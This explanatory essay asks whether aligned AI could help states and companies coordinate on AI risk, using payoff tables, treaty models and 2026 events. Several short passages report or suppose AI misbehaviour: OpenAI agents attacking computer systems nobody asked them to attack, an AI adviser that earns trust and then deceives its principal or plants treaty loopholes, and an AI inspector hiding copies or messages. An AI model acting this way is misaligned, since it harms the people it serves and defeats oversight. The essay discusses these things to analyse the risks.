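# Can aligned AI help solve global coordination problems, and does alignment also extend what unsafe systems can do?

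## What do alignment, safety and coordination mean in this question?

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers or users want. It matters for safety, because a system that pursues unintended goals can do damage, and commercially, because people pay for systems that do as they ask. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) observes that the same techniques often serve both purposes. Coordination is an older subject, studied mostly in economics and political science. It concerns situations in which states, companies or individuals would all gain from acting together but fail to, as when rival powers each build weapons they would all rather live without.

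The question involves two claims. The coordination claim is that AI systems that reliably do what people want could help states and companies reach and keep agreements on global risks. The extension claim is that the techniques that make AI systems do what people want also make them competent at more tasks and more widely used, without making them safe at those tasks.

The two claims are logically independent. Similarly, satellite photographs let states count one another's missile silos, which helps with arms control treaties, and also help states aim at the silos. Accepting the point about treaties gives no reason to accept or reject the point about aiming. Both claims about AI could be false. Aligned systems might be bad at diplomacy, and alignment techniques might add safety as fast as they add competence. If both claims are true, the net effect depends on how large each effect is and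 which comes first.

Both claims appear in a single discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten research fields by how much each would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, one point out of ten. He also argued that progress in alignment generally would hasten the release of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that aligned systems might help people negotiate or draft agreements.

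### Alignment, competence and safety

In its narrow sense, alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developer or user intends. The person or organisation the system acts for is its principal. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gives the standard definition of this narrow sense, in which an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because he believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because the definition covers motives and not knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant may also misread an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect.

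Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. He warns against equating a system's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he points out, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it.

Critch separates two meanings of "alignment" that writers often conflate. Intent alignment means getting a system to try to do what a person or institution wants, and impact alignment means getting it to succeed. The assistant with the apples is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Critch also mentions a much broader usage, in which "alignment" means that people develop and use AI technology in ways that fit human values overall, but he would rather call that humanitarian AI governance. The definition matters here because, if "aligned"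 meant "good for humanity", it would make little sense to ask whether alignment can extend what unsafe systems do.

Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. Guest and colleagues define it by the developer's intentions because they consider this the more common arrangement for the most advanced systems. Developers and users usually want the same thing from a chatbot, but not when a user asks how to build a biological weapon. A system that refuses is more aligned with its developer and less aligned with that user.

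Doing a job well is also different from doing it safely. Suppose a landlord asks a pest controller to clear a block of flats of mice by Friday, and he succeeds by scattering loose poison along a stairwell where children play. This is competent performance, which means completing the user's task to the standard they asked for. It is not safe performance, which means completing a task without causing serious harm to anyone, including in situations that did not come up in training or testing. The method is unsafe even if no child touches the poison this week, because the pest controller will use it again in the next building.

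The pest controller may have been aligned with the landlord throughout. Perhaps he did not realize that children used the stairs, in which case better knowledge would have fixed the problem. Or perhaps he knew, and also knew that the landlord did not care, in which case making him more faithful to the landlord would not have protected the children. This gap between serving the client and keeping other people safe is harder to spot when the worker is an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions, often for hours, with little human input. The user sees the finished job and may never look at the steps.

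Critch distinguishes accidents from externalities. An accident happens when a system botches the task for its own principal. An externality is a problem the system creates for somebody else. It can be unilateral, like the poison on the stairs, or multilateral, when it results from the interaction between the system and another party. For example, two pest controllers in adjoining buildings might each wash away a dose of poison that their shared drain could absorb on its own, but the two doses together foul the drain. Critch thinks that multilateral externalities are the hardest to avoid and that the law deals poorly with them because no single party is responsible.

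### How many people, and how many systems?

The drain is a problem of how many parties are involved, and Critch similarly sorts research fields by the simplest combination of people and AI systems to which each applies.

| People | AI systems | Illustration | Fields that Critch places here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | An assistant works for its user | Preference learning, side-effect minimisation, human-robot interaction, interpretability |
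| One | Many | A manager directs a team of agents | None of the ten |
| Many | One | Several states consult one AI mediator | Fairness, computational social choice |
| Many | Many | Each state sends its own AI delegate | Accountability |

Three further fields, including the training of several AI systems together, have headings that don't mention people. An AI mediator gathers the views of several parties and proposes terms to them without representing any of them. An AI delegate negotiates or acts for one party. Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that turn many individuals' preferences into a group decision.

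Alignment in the narrow sense belongs in the top row. Critch says about half of his motivation for writing was the concern that progress there is not enough to keep humanity safe, because the dangers that worry him most come from many people and many systems interacting. His scores, which he calls entirely subjective, mostly rise with the number of people involved. Interpretability, the effort to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to humans, is an exception. It is in the top row but gets eight out of ten, partly because institutions that can see into one another's systems may find it easier to make treaties.

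Christiano doubted that the top and bottom rows are so far apart. In his replies to Critch, he described two ordinary routes from one to the other: firms and governments can use the same alignment techniques as individuals, and AI systems that represent individual people can deal with each other in markets and democracies. Critch answered that amplifying everyone's individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier or better able to survive, and could hasten a destructive outcome. He thought AI systems also have to fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. The two disagree about how much of the many-to-many problem would remain if every system served its own principal well.

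### Coordination problems

In a coordination problem, each party's own incentives or lack of trust lead to an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. This definition covers two different kinds of problem, and a table of payoffs shows the difference. Two AI developers, A and B, can each hold back a powerful new system for further testing or race to release it. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

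| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still gain by racing.

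Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use nearly the same table to represent the view that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work). Their table gives each side 2 when both race. They reject this view, and they caution that only the ranking of the numbers is meaningful.

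The lone racer's payoff might be 2 instead of 4 if a developer that rushes ahead alone is likely to lose control of what it builds or to provoke its rival into sabotage.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does better by holding back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. The game now has two stable outcomes, and mutual trust is enough to reach the better one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

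The payoffs determine how much trust A needs. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the original table, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* whatever *p* is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls such cut-offs minimum trust thresholds, and adds that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

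The threshold can be much lower than one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race between states to artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff is read first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

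There may also be no coordination problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer earns 2.4 in a round for being unsafe alone, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe developers are better off than two safe ones, so a single round is a game known as Deadlock. Over a whole race, unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing the winnings. Once that risk can exceed about 13 per cent, two safe developers expect more in total than two unsafe ones, and the race becomes a dilemma. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about whether they are in a Deadlock or a dilemma.

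### Five obstacles to agreement

The tables make the developers' problem simpler than it would be in practice. Each developer has one rival and two possible moves, and knows exactly what every outcome is worth to both sides. Real parties face five obstacles.

1. Finding acceptable terms. "Hold back" is one cell in a table, but an actual agreement has to settle what the parties will limit, by how much, for how long and with which exemptions. Each version favours somebody.
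2. Hidden information. A party knows how far ahead it is and what it would settle for. The others do not, and it may gain by misleading them.
3. Incentives to stay out. When two developers agree to hold back, a third that never signed may be able to collect the lone racer's payoff.
4. Checking compliance, or verification: finding out whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Without it, A has little basis for putting *p* above one half or anywhere else.
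5. Making promises binding. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it costly or impossible to break a promise. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a public pledge as a relatively weak example, since a state that breaks one loses credibility.

The last two obstacles depend on each other, as the prisoner's dilemma table shows. Suppose both developers accept a penalty worth 2 for racing. A developer that races alone then gets 2 instead of 4, and if both race, each gets −1. A therefore does better by holding back, whether B holds back (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1). This assumes that inspectors catch every violation. If they catch half, the expected penalty falls to 1, and A does equally well by racing or holding back. The developers would then need better inspectors or a heavier penalty.

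## Why might aligned AI help solve global coordination problems?

The inspectors, lawyers, scientists and diplomats who work on a treaty are scarce and expensive. The case for using AI in coordination starts from this scarcity and has four steps.

1. Some agreements fail because the parties lack analysis, lack the time to work through every issue, or lack a go-between whom they all trust.
2. AI systems can do much of this work cheaply.
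3. The parties benefit only if they can rely on the systems to do what they intend.
4. Alignment is therefore a condition of the benefit.

The first step covers only some coordination failures. A better negotiator wouldn't help if two governments would both rather race than hold back. The conclusion is also only that alignment is necessary for the benefit, not that it is sufficient.

A commenter under Critch's 2020 post gave an example of the third step. Once people can build an AI system that does what one person wants, they could build one that helps two people draw up a contract within rules that a third person wrote. The commenter had in mind incomplete contracts, which don't cover every future circumstance. A system that helps with these has to judge what the parties would want in cases they never discussed, and the commenter warned that "slipshod" alignment might not be enough.

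### Buying time

Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, argued that solving "AI control", roughly what most researchers now call alignment, only delays the need for global coordination but is probably very valuable anyway. The need remains because AI may not be the last dangerous technology, and someone could still tell an AI system that follows instructions to design a new weapon. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, similarly thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever escapes control.

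A delay could be worth a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose states have a 20 per cent chance of building institutions that can keep dangerous technologies in check before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic if unaligned, and a 60 per cent chance of building them before the next danger of that size. In 20 per cent of cases, solving alignment makes no difference, because the institutions would have stopped anyone from releasing the unaligned system. In 40 per cent, the institutions aren't built in time for either danger, so the next one does the damage instead. In the remaining 40 per cent, solving alignment prevents a catastrophe. If there were no further dangers, it would do so in 80 per cent of cases. The need for later coordination therefore halves the value of alignment in this example, but that value is still large.

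The answer depends on how much more likely states are to organise if they have more time. If the next danger follows within months, the 60 per cent chance falls towards 20 and the delay achieves almost nothing. It rises if aligned AI systems make states better at reaching agreements.

### Governing with AI, or negotiating with it?

Critch saw two ways alignment might help prevent human extinction. People could use the idea as a metaphor when thinking about how to steer the global effects of AI, or they could use alignment techniques directly to govern powerful AI technologies designed to make the world safer. He objected that the direct use was essentially an attempt to take over the world in the name of safety, which he thought was not something to encourage lots of people to do.

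In a reply to Critch's post, Christiano said he also opposed such takeovers but called the objection "a bit of a leap", since using aligned systems to negotiate or draft agreements would not amount to taking over the world. He also thought Critch's list left out the most direct benefit of alignment, which is that developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to end up with very competent systems doing things that nobody wants.

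The two uses of AI differ in whether the people affected have agreed. A government that used AI to shut down laboratories in other countries would be imposing its will on them, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes, even if an AI drafted it. The difference shrinks if the treaty also gives an AI system the power to enforce its terms, because a state that signed may later want to leave.

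Christiano also recommended improving the relevant institutions directly, in anticipation of the changes AI will bring, and making AI relatively better at the tasks that help guide society in a good direction. He considered the latter one of the most important kinds of research apart from alignment.

Critch doubted that good alignment would lead to good bargaining. In later replies, he described companies run by automated chief executives. At first, each system meets regularly with its board, which keeps it close to the board's wishes but makes the company slow. The board then tells the system to act without the meetings, even though the system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but nobody manages to strike a bargain to stop it. Torges (2021) made a similar argument in *Coordination challenges for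 preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He thinks bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning each system does not sufficiently address this risk.

Critch concludes that one more researcher would do more good by working on bargaining than on alignment, which technology companies already have good reason to pursue. He admits that cheaper alignment would make the boards' bad trade less tempting. His story is also open to Christiano's reply, because the boards had obedient managers but no mediator, which is the kind of system Christiano suggested building.

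Critch describes another way technical work can help people coordinate. He uses the term "governance demands" for social and political pressure on AI developers, such as pressure to make AI fair or to make sure it does not cause human extinction. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but this is harder when the technique is one year away, and harder still when it already exists. Researchers who publish a working method therefore make it more likely that the demand will become a law or a professional standard. Critch's examples are research on fairness and interpretability, but a commenter applied the same reasoning to alignment. If good alignment techniques exist, governments and companies have something feasible to agree on, and governments can more credibly insist that companies stop releasing products that do things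 nobody wants.

### Which tools would help with which obstacles?

Christiano's second recommendation has since become a research programme at Forethought, a research organisation. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes nine applications of AI. Some would help people foresee problems, some would help them coordinate, and some would address particular risks such as pandemics. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), also from Forethought, describes nineteen tools. Most of the tools in the two publications relate to one of the five obstacles to agreement, though neither publication sorts them that way.

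| Obstacle | Tools proposed in 2025 | Tools sketched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding acceptable terms | Automated negotiation | Fast facilitation of group decisions; automated negotiation; scenario planning |
| Hidden information | Forecasting; fact-checking and similar aids to public knowledge | Instant forecasts; automated analysis of public sources; tracking of who has been reliable; tracing of where claims come from; notes on misleading content; flags on misleading rhetoric; tests of AI systems for bias and manipulation |
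| Incentives to stay out | Information security | A network that introduces potential partners |
| Checking compliance | Treaty verification; monitoring that protects privacy | Confidential monitoring and verification; monitoring of institutions on behalf of the public |
| Making promises binding | Treaty enforcement | Cheap and neutral arbitration |
| None directly | AI for philosophy; automated AI safety research; monitoring for pandemic pathogens | Recommender systems that users endorse; personalised learning; automated briefings; coaching in reflection; warnings before a regrettable action |

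In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator looks for a deal using information that the parties give it in confidence. Suppose two developers are discussing a pause. Developer A would accept at most eight months, and developer B would accept no less than five. A would prefer five months and B would prefer eight, so neither wants to reveal its limit first. A mediator that knows both limits can propose the halfway point, six and a half months, without disclosing either limit. Confidentiality makes honesty less risky for the developers, but either may still do better by lying. If A gives its limit as six months, the halfway point drops to five and a half.

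A state may be willing to prove that it is keeping to an agreement but unwilling to let a rival's inspectors see its secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems could monitor compliance confidentially, serving as arms inspectors that the parties trust not to leak. The parties could erase an AI inspector's records once it had delivered its report, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory. They would still need to make sure that the system kept no hidden copy and that its report contained no hidden message.

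The proposals offer least to the party that is tempted to stay out. Better information security would limit the spread of powerful models, so an outsider would find it harder to steal what the signatories had held back. Introductions between potential partners might help somebody build a coalition, but they do not reduce what an outsider gains by racing. More promisingly, the 2025 proposal also suggests that AI systems could search through a great many possible agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of each. They might find terms that the reluctant party prefers to staying out, though no such terms exist if racing alone benefits it enough.

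Treaty enforcement is the coordination tool closest to what Critch feared. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write that sufficiently robust AI systems could have the power to enforce some treaty provisions. They also warn that small groups could use coordination tools to gain power over everyone else.

### Why could a few months matter?

Companies will build many of these tools without encouragement, because customers will pay for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this, and say it is hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. They think extra effort might bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or a few months. It might bring tools that have less of a market, or that few people have thought of, forward by many months or even years.

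They argue that small gains could still matter, because AI is changing so fast that a few months can separate very different levels of capability. A modest speed-up could let a protection arrive before the danger it guards against. Suppose an AI system that can help someone design a pandemic virus becomes available in month 30, and a screening system that can stop laboratories from synthesising the virus is ready in month 33. For three months, nothing blocks the attack. If researchers can finish the screening system four months sooner, it is ready in month 29, before the danger exists. The same four months would achieve much less if the screening system had been due in month 20, because it would have been ready before the danger anyway. If it had been due in month 50, the speed-up would shorten the exposure from twenty months to sixteen, which still leaves plenty of time for an attack.

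Speeding up a protection makes it arrive before the danger instead of after it only if it would have been late by less than the time saved. Suppose the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it. A three-month speed-up then has a 3 in 24 chance, or one in eight, of changing which comes first. If the range is five years either way, the chance falls to 3 in 120, or one in forty. The timing argument is therefore strongest for tools that would otherwise arrive at about the same time as the danger they address, and anyone choosing which tool to work on has to guess which ones those are.

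A coordination tool helps only once governments and companies rely on it, which may be long after it first works. For example, even a perfect treaty inspector is no use until both sides accept it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give a second reason to focus on speeding up protective tools rather than delaying dangerous capabilities. One organisation can often speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need a consensus among the developers who could build it. This makes speeding up protective tools more attractive when coordination is hard to achieve.

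### How to speed up one tool and not another

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to get a particular AI tool built sooner. The first is to supply data and tests, because AI models learn a task faster when developers have good examples of it and a reliable way to score attempts. For example, records of past mistakes could help train AI advisers that prevent bad decisions, and a public benchmark could help developers improve negotiation tools. The second is to improve how existing models perform on the task, through further training or through scaffolding, which is software that breaks a model's work into steps and connects it to other tools. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it can still be worth doing if the improvement comes at a critical moment.

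The third way is to influence which fields get computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, progress in a field will depend more on how much computing power data centre owners give it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest winning over company leaders and governments in advance, so that protective applications are among the first to get large amounts of automated research. The fourth way is to remove obstacles that have little to do with AI. A tool may need a better interface, a trusted brand, or privacy technology that makes a cautious organisation willing to try it.

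This work may speed up AI in general, a problem Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss in an appendix. How serious it is depends on how much of the work benefits other uses. If a project brings a protective tool forward by four months and the matching danger forward by one, the tool gains three months on the danger. If it brings both forward by four months, the tool gains nothing, and everyone has less time to prepare for both.

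The four methods probably differ in how much they help other uses. A trusted brand for a treaty-checking service does little for anyone building weapons. A benchmark for negotiation is riskier, because a system that learns to find good deals may also learn to persuade and bluff. Scaffolding that lets a model work longer on a treaty might let it work longer on almost anything. The computing method could slightly slow dangerous uses by taking processors away from them, unless the owners buy more.

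Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are confident enough to suggest that around 30 per cent of people who work on existential risk should focus on such tools now. That figure is a judgement about priorities, and someone who expected the work to contribute more to dangerous uses would choose a lower one.

### Why might an unaligned adviser be worse than none?

The third step of the argument is that the parties benefit only if they can rely on the AI system. The earlier trust dilemma shows how an unreliable adviser could be worse than none. In that dilemma, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If developer A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that developer B will hold back, A does best without advice to race, with an expected payoff of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

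Now suppose an AI adviser studies B and predicts whether it will hold back or race, and A matches the prediction. If the adviser is always right, A expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8. A wrong prediction in either direction lowers A's payoff by one point, so if the adviser is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, A expects 1.8 − *e*. A would do better without the adviser if it were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

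A capable adviser with aims of its own is more dangerous than a plainly incompetent one, which A would soon stop listening to. The capable adviser could be right about small matters for years, until A depended on it, and then mislead A when a false report would help the adviser most. Its skill would also make the deception harder to catch. For example, it could write a treaty loophole that nobody found until after the signing. If B used the same adviser, both sides could be wrong at once.

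Such an adviser might also be hard to dismiss. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said people may find it hard to take work back from AI systems that are not doing what they want, because there may be no comparably efficient way to get the work done and because people may be unsure how well things are going. He added that opting out could itself be "a very hard coordination problem". A state that dismissed its AI negotiators would be at a disadvantage in every negotiation until its rivals dismissed theirs.

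Some tools require more trust than others. Diplomats can read a draft clause by clause before they sign it, and anyone can compare a forecaster's past predictions with what happened. The third step applies most strongly to confidential mediators and inspectors. They are useful because they see information that one side can't, so that side can't check their conclusions against the evidence.

It also matters who the system is aligned with. A delegate needs the trust of only one principal, but a mediator or an inspector needs the trust of parties who distrust each other. A Chinese negotiator has no reason to believe the reports of an inspector that does exactly what its American developer intends. Both governments would first need to examine how the system was built and agree that it favours neither.

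## What stops states and AI companies from agreeing?

The case for AI assistance starts from agreements that fail because the parties lack analysis, time or a trusted go-between. But many agreements fail because each party gains by leaving the sacrifice to the others, even though everyone knows which outcome would be better. A more capable adviser would be of little use to a government in that position, because it would only confirm that the government is better off staying out.

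### Why a good treaty can stay small

In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett worked out how badly this problem limits environmental treaties. There is no world government to force states to join or stay in a treaty, so he looked for self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A linear version of his model is a prisoner's dilemma with 100 identical countries. If a country cuts its emissions, it loses 2.5, and every country, including itself, gains 1. A country that cuts on its own initiative therefore has a net loss of 1.5, however many others are cutting. So without a treaty nobody cuts, and everyone gets 0. If all 100 cut, each gets 100 − 2.5, or 97.5.

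Now suppose some countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Each cut costs 2.5 and brings every member a benefit of 1. If there are two members, a cut brings them only 2 in total, so neither cuts. A third member raises the total to 3, so all three cut.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
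| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| 50 | 47.5 | 49 | Yes |
| 100 | 97.5 | 99 | Yes |

The stable treaty has three members. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting and the leaver gets nothing. With four members, each would do better to leave, because the other three would keep cutting and the leaver would benefit without making any cuts itself. The three members get 0.5 each and the 97 outsiders get 3 each, for a total of 292.5, or 3 per cent of the 9,750 that full cooperation would produce.

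In this model, almost every country signs the treaty only when there is little to gain from cooperating. If cutting costs each country 97.5 instead of 2.5, the stable treaty has 98 members, because a group needs that many before its members gain by cutting. Full cooperation would then leave each country only 2.5 better off.

Agreement is easier, however, when fewer countries are involved. Suppose only two countries matter and cutting emissions costs each of them 1.5. If both sign, each gets 0.5. If either leaves, the other stops cutting and both get 0, so both stay. The United States and China are closer to this position on frontier AI than the world is on climate, provided that each can tell when the other has left and no third country catches up.

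### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

A treaty can also change the payoffs. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.05. Apart from trade, joining lowers a country's payoff by a net 1.5. Once the treaty has 31 members, an outsider loses more than that in trade, so it prefers to join, and all the remaining countries do the same. If refusing to trade hurts the member as much as the outsider, the tipping point rises to 65 members.

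A minimum-participation rule could require all 100 countries to join before the treaty takes effect. A country that refuses would then get 0 instead of 97.5, so it joins. But the other countries may not stick to the rule. If one country holds out, the remaining 99 would each get 96.5 by going ahead without it. A holdout that expects them to do so will hope to get 99.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both devices. It could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Because of the participation rule, outsiders would lose access to most of the market from the start. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and every UN member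 state eventually joined. But the negotiators had an easier problem than Barrett's 100 countries, because chemical companies could develop substitutes and the American government estimated that the United States would gain from cutting even if it cut alone.

In the model, an AI adviser wouldn't help a country decide whether to sign, because every country already knows every number. It could still help design the agreement, since somebody had to think of the trade restrictions and find a threshold that enough countries would accept. But members must also be willing to carry out their threats, which good drafting doesn't ensure.

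### The attempt to slow down AI in 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against acting unilaterally, according to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). They saw a better outcome but thought competition stood in its way, much as one would expect from the objection.

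On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing the improvement of AI models because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, since it could do so without anyone else's consent.

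Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Within ten days, customers had sued all four companies. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California who consider the public agreement an illegal restraint on competition. Amodei had already written in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

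Neither government offered to slow down. President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto's newsletter, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newsletter also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

On 25 September the White House announced that the US and China had agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also promised to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI,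 where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its next model.

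### What had followed by December?

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not specifically define superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

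The most specific commitment was about the military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. This commitment may have been easier to make because each side can keep a person in the chain of command without giving up any of its progress in AI.

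The companies asked for further limits on AI development on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on using AI to build better AI. One idea was to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond human understanding. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to the Axios article.

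On 3 December the White House said the accord's signatories had agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but there is no announced penalty for missing them.

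Anthropic also slowed down on its own. It postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that this came soon after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion. A simple prisoner's dilemma doesn't predict such a delay. Perhaps a six-week delay does a leading company little harm, or perhaps customers and recruits reward caution, as Amodei argues. The delay was also partial, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that would make up some of the lost time.

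### Which obstacles could AI reduce?

The sticking points of 2026 include examples of all five obstacles to agreement.

| Obstacle | Sticking point in 2026 | Could AI assistance reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding acceptable terms | Vague guardrails; no public threshold for an incident alert; a dispute over what rules would cost small companies | Yes, if the parties want precise terms |
| Hidden information | Uncertainty about each side's lead and about who would accept a pause that bound everyone | Partly |
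| Incentives to stay out | Trump's belief that the winner of the race wins everything; Chinese suspicion that a slowdown would preserve an American lead | Very little |
| Checking compliance | Evaluators without full access; no common auditor or test | Potentially a lot |
| Making promises binding | A voluntary accord; no new law; an antitrust suit against the companies | Very little |

AI could most easily help with the wording of an agreement. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. An AI system could draft twenty definitions of a reportable incident in an afternoon and show which past incidents each one covers. Lawyers could do this too, though more slowly, and both governments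 have plenty of them. Vague language can also help leaders who want to announce an agreement without giving anything up.

Some disputes over terms are about which companies the cost of compliance would hurt most. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones can't. Safety advocates respond that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. AI could estimate what each rule would cost companies of different sizes and search for exemptions that add little risk, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept to help start-ups.

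Hidden information is a problem even when people speak at length in public. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that bound everyone would address the first reason. If Amodei would then accept one, he is in a dilemma that an agreement could solve, but if he would still refuse, he is in a Deadlock. A confidential AI mediator could put the same question to every company and reveal only whether they all said yes, though some might not answer truthfully.

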